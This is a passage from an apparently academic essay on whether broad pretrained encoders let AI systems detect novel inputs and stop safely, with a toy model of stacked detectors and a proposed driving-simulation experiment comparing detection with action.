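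On balance, broad encoders answer the objection for tasks with a fixed purpose and mostly ordinary surprises, such as monitoring wildlife with a camera, because designers can specify which differences matter and the encoder can represent them. Much more of the objection stands for a machine that must cope with anything, because nobody can specify in advance which differences will matter.

### What if the input is new to the encoder too?

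A broad encoder can help a narrow system detect inputs outside its task, but some inputs will also be new to the encoder. Detecting that the encoder is unreliable on those inputs would require another detector with a still broader encoder, so the objection seems to recur at each step. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) supports this worry, since it describes even very large models as bounded by their training data and liable to be confidently wrong about rare cases.

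Dietterich pictures the problem as four nested sets of possibilities. The smallest contains what the task requires, the second everything the system's features can represent, the third everything its designers know about, and the largest everything that could happen. In a narrow system, the features cover only the task. In a foundation model, he argues, they cover nearly everything the designers know about, although what the model has learned may be unreliable.

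But an encoder can still represent what distinguishes a kind of input it has never seen in training. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, a motorised board that balances on a single wheel. An encoder that had never seen one might still have the right features to distinguish it from every known object, in which case no further detector would be needed. This is an expectation, not an experimental result, though pretraining did help about as much on the nine NINCO classes without a matching pretraining category as on the rest.

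The regress is a real problem when the encoder discards the very detail that makes an input novel. Adding detectors helps only if they have different blind spots. Suppose that a share $b$ of novel inputs is invisible to every detector, that each detector independently misses a share $m$ of the others, and that each wrongly rejects a share $f$ of known inputs. If the system stops when any of $k$ detectors raises an alarm, then

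$$\text{missed} = b + (1-b)\,m^k, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With $b$ = 5%, $m$ = 30% and $f$ = 5%, the results are:

| Detectors | Novel inputs missed | Known inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 18.5% |

Adding detectors cannot reduce the missed share below 5%, and each one adds false alarms. Encoders trained on similar web data probably miss many of the same inputs, so $b$ could be much larger in practice.

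The regress counts against common sense as well as stopping, though. Even a system with excellent common sense would miss a difference that its sensors or features could not register, and so would a person. The regress does rule out a guarantee. As Dietterich (2025) writes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty". The designers have to decide how many misses they can tolerate.

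In practice, people are the last detectors in the chain. Dietterich treats safety as a control problem in which drivers, engineers and regulators detect unexpected disturbances and compensate for them. He says that only humans do this today. People can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt, even if no detector raised an alarm at the time.

Some near misses take considerable understanding to detect. Suppose a pedestrian jumps out of the way of an oncoming car. The car's records show that it kept the required two metres away, so it registers no problem. To recognise the danger, someone has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich says AI still needs methods for this. Such reasoning is much closer to using Mitchell and Krakauer's causal concepts than to measuring a distance between embeddings.

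### Does detection take less understanding than action?

A defender of the stopping proposal can accept all this and still reply that detection takes less understanding than acting well. The traffic light stuck on red supports this. An image detector would not help, because every camera image looks normal, but a timer could raise an alarm after five minutes. Deciding whether to edge forward, turn round or call someone requires knowledge of traffic laws, other drivers and the purpose of the trip.

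*Understanding Understanding* offers one way to describe this difference, because its framework varies with the questions a system must answer and the explanations it must give. A detector only has to answer one yes-or-no question, with no explanation, while a system that acts has to answer many questions about what would happen next.

But detection is not simply an easier part of action, because a system can act well without detecting novelty. A car that brakes for every large object in its path will brake for an elephant without detecting that elephants are new to it. Training for detection can also make a system worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of outside images, which helped it detect most kinds of novel class. But its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than ten percentage points.

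Queloz and Beckmann give a more general reason not to infer one ability from the other. If a person can explain how something works, we can usually expect them to predict and control it too. Language models produce their answers through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, so their success at one task is much weaker evidence of success at a related one. For example, the monitor for the simulated robot arm could spot confusing scenes but not predict the arm's failures.

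The air-taxi tests come closest to comparing the two abilities. A simple detector found the anomalies, and GPT-4 judged which ones mattered. The results fit the idea that detection needs less than judgment does, but the tests used different models for the two tasks and gave them different information.

A better experiment would use the same encoders for detecting novelty and for choosing a response, and vary only their breadth. Researchers could pretrain encoders of one size on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 categories, keeping the total number of images the same and excluding the novel test objects. A simulated car with a narrow controller would then encounter near-novel objects. In one condition, a simple detector on the encoder's embeddings would determine when the car stops. In the other, an equally simple model on the same embeddings would choose between continuing, slowing down, steering around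 the object and stopping. Researchers would train both the detector and the model only on known situations.

Since AUROC cannot measure the quality of actions, the comparison needs a common unit, such as the total harm from collisions, delays and needless stops. Let $H_0$ be the harm when the controller never intervenes. Let $H_{\text{stop}}(b)$ and $H_{\text{act}}(b)$ be the harm under the two arrangements with an encoder of breadth $b$, and let $H^*_{\text{stop}}$ and $H^*_{\text{act}}$ be the harm if detection or the choice of action were perfect. The share of the possible benefit that each arrangement achieves is

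$$R_{\text{stop}}(b) = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{stop}}(b)}{H_0 - H^*_{\text{stop}}}, \qquad R_{\text{act}}(b) = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{act}}(b)}{H_0 - H^*_{\text{act}}}.$$

Suppose the controller alone causes 100 units of harm, perfect detection would reduce that to 40, and perfect action would reduce it to 10. With the 1,000-category encoder, stopping leaves 55 units and choosing an action leaves 73. Detection then achieves 45/60, or 75%, of its possible benefit, while action achieves 27/90, or 30%. If action reached 75% only with the 10,000-category encoder, it would need ten times as many categories as detection, which would strongly support the reply. If both reached 75% with the same number of categories, the system would have to learn as much to stop as to choose an action.

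The test would have to include places where stopping is dangerous, such as a level crossing, and novel objects that are harmless. Without them, a detector that stopped at everything unusual would look better than it should. Researchers would also need to report near and far novelty separately. Even narrow networks can often reject plainly different objects, so a large advantage for detection on those objects would be weak evidence for or against the objection.
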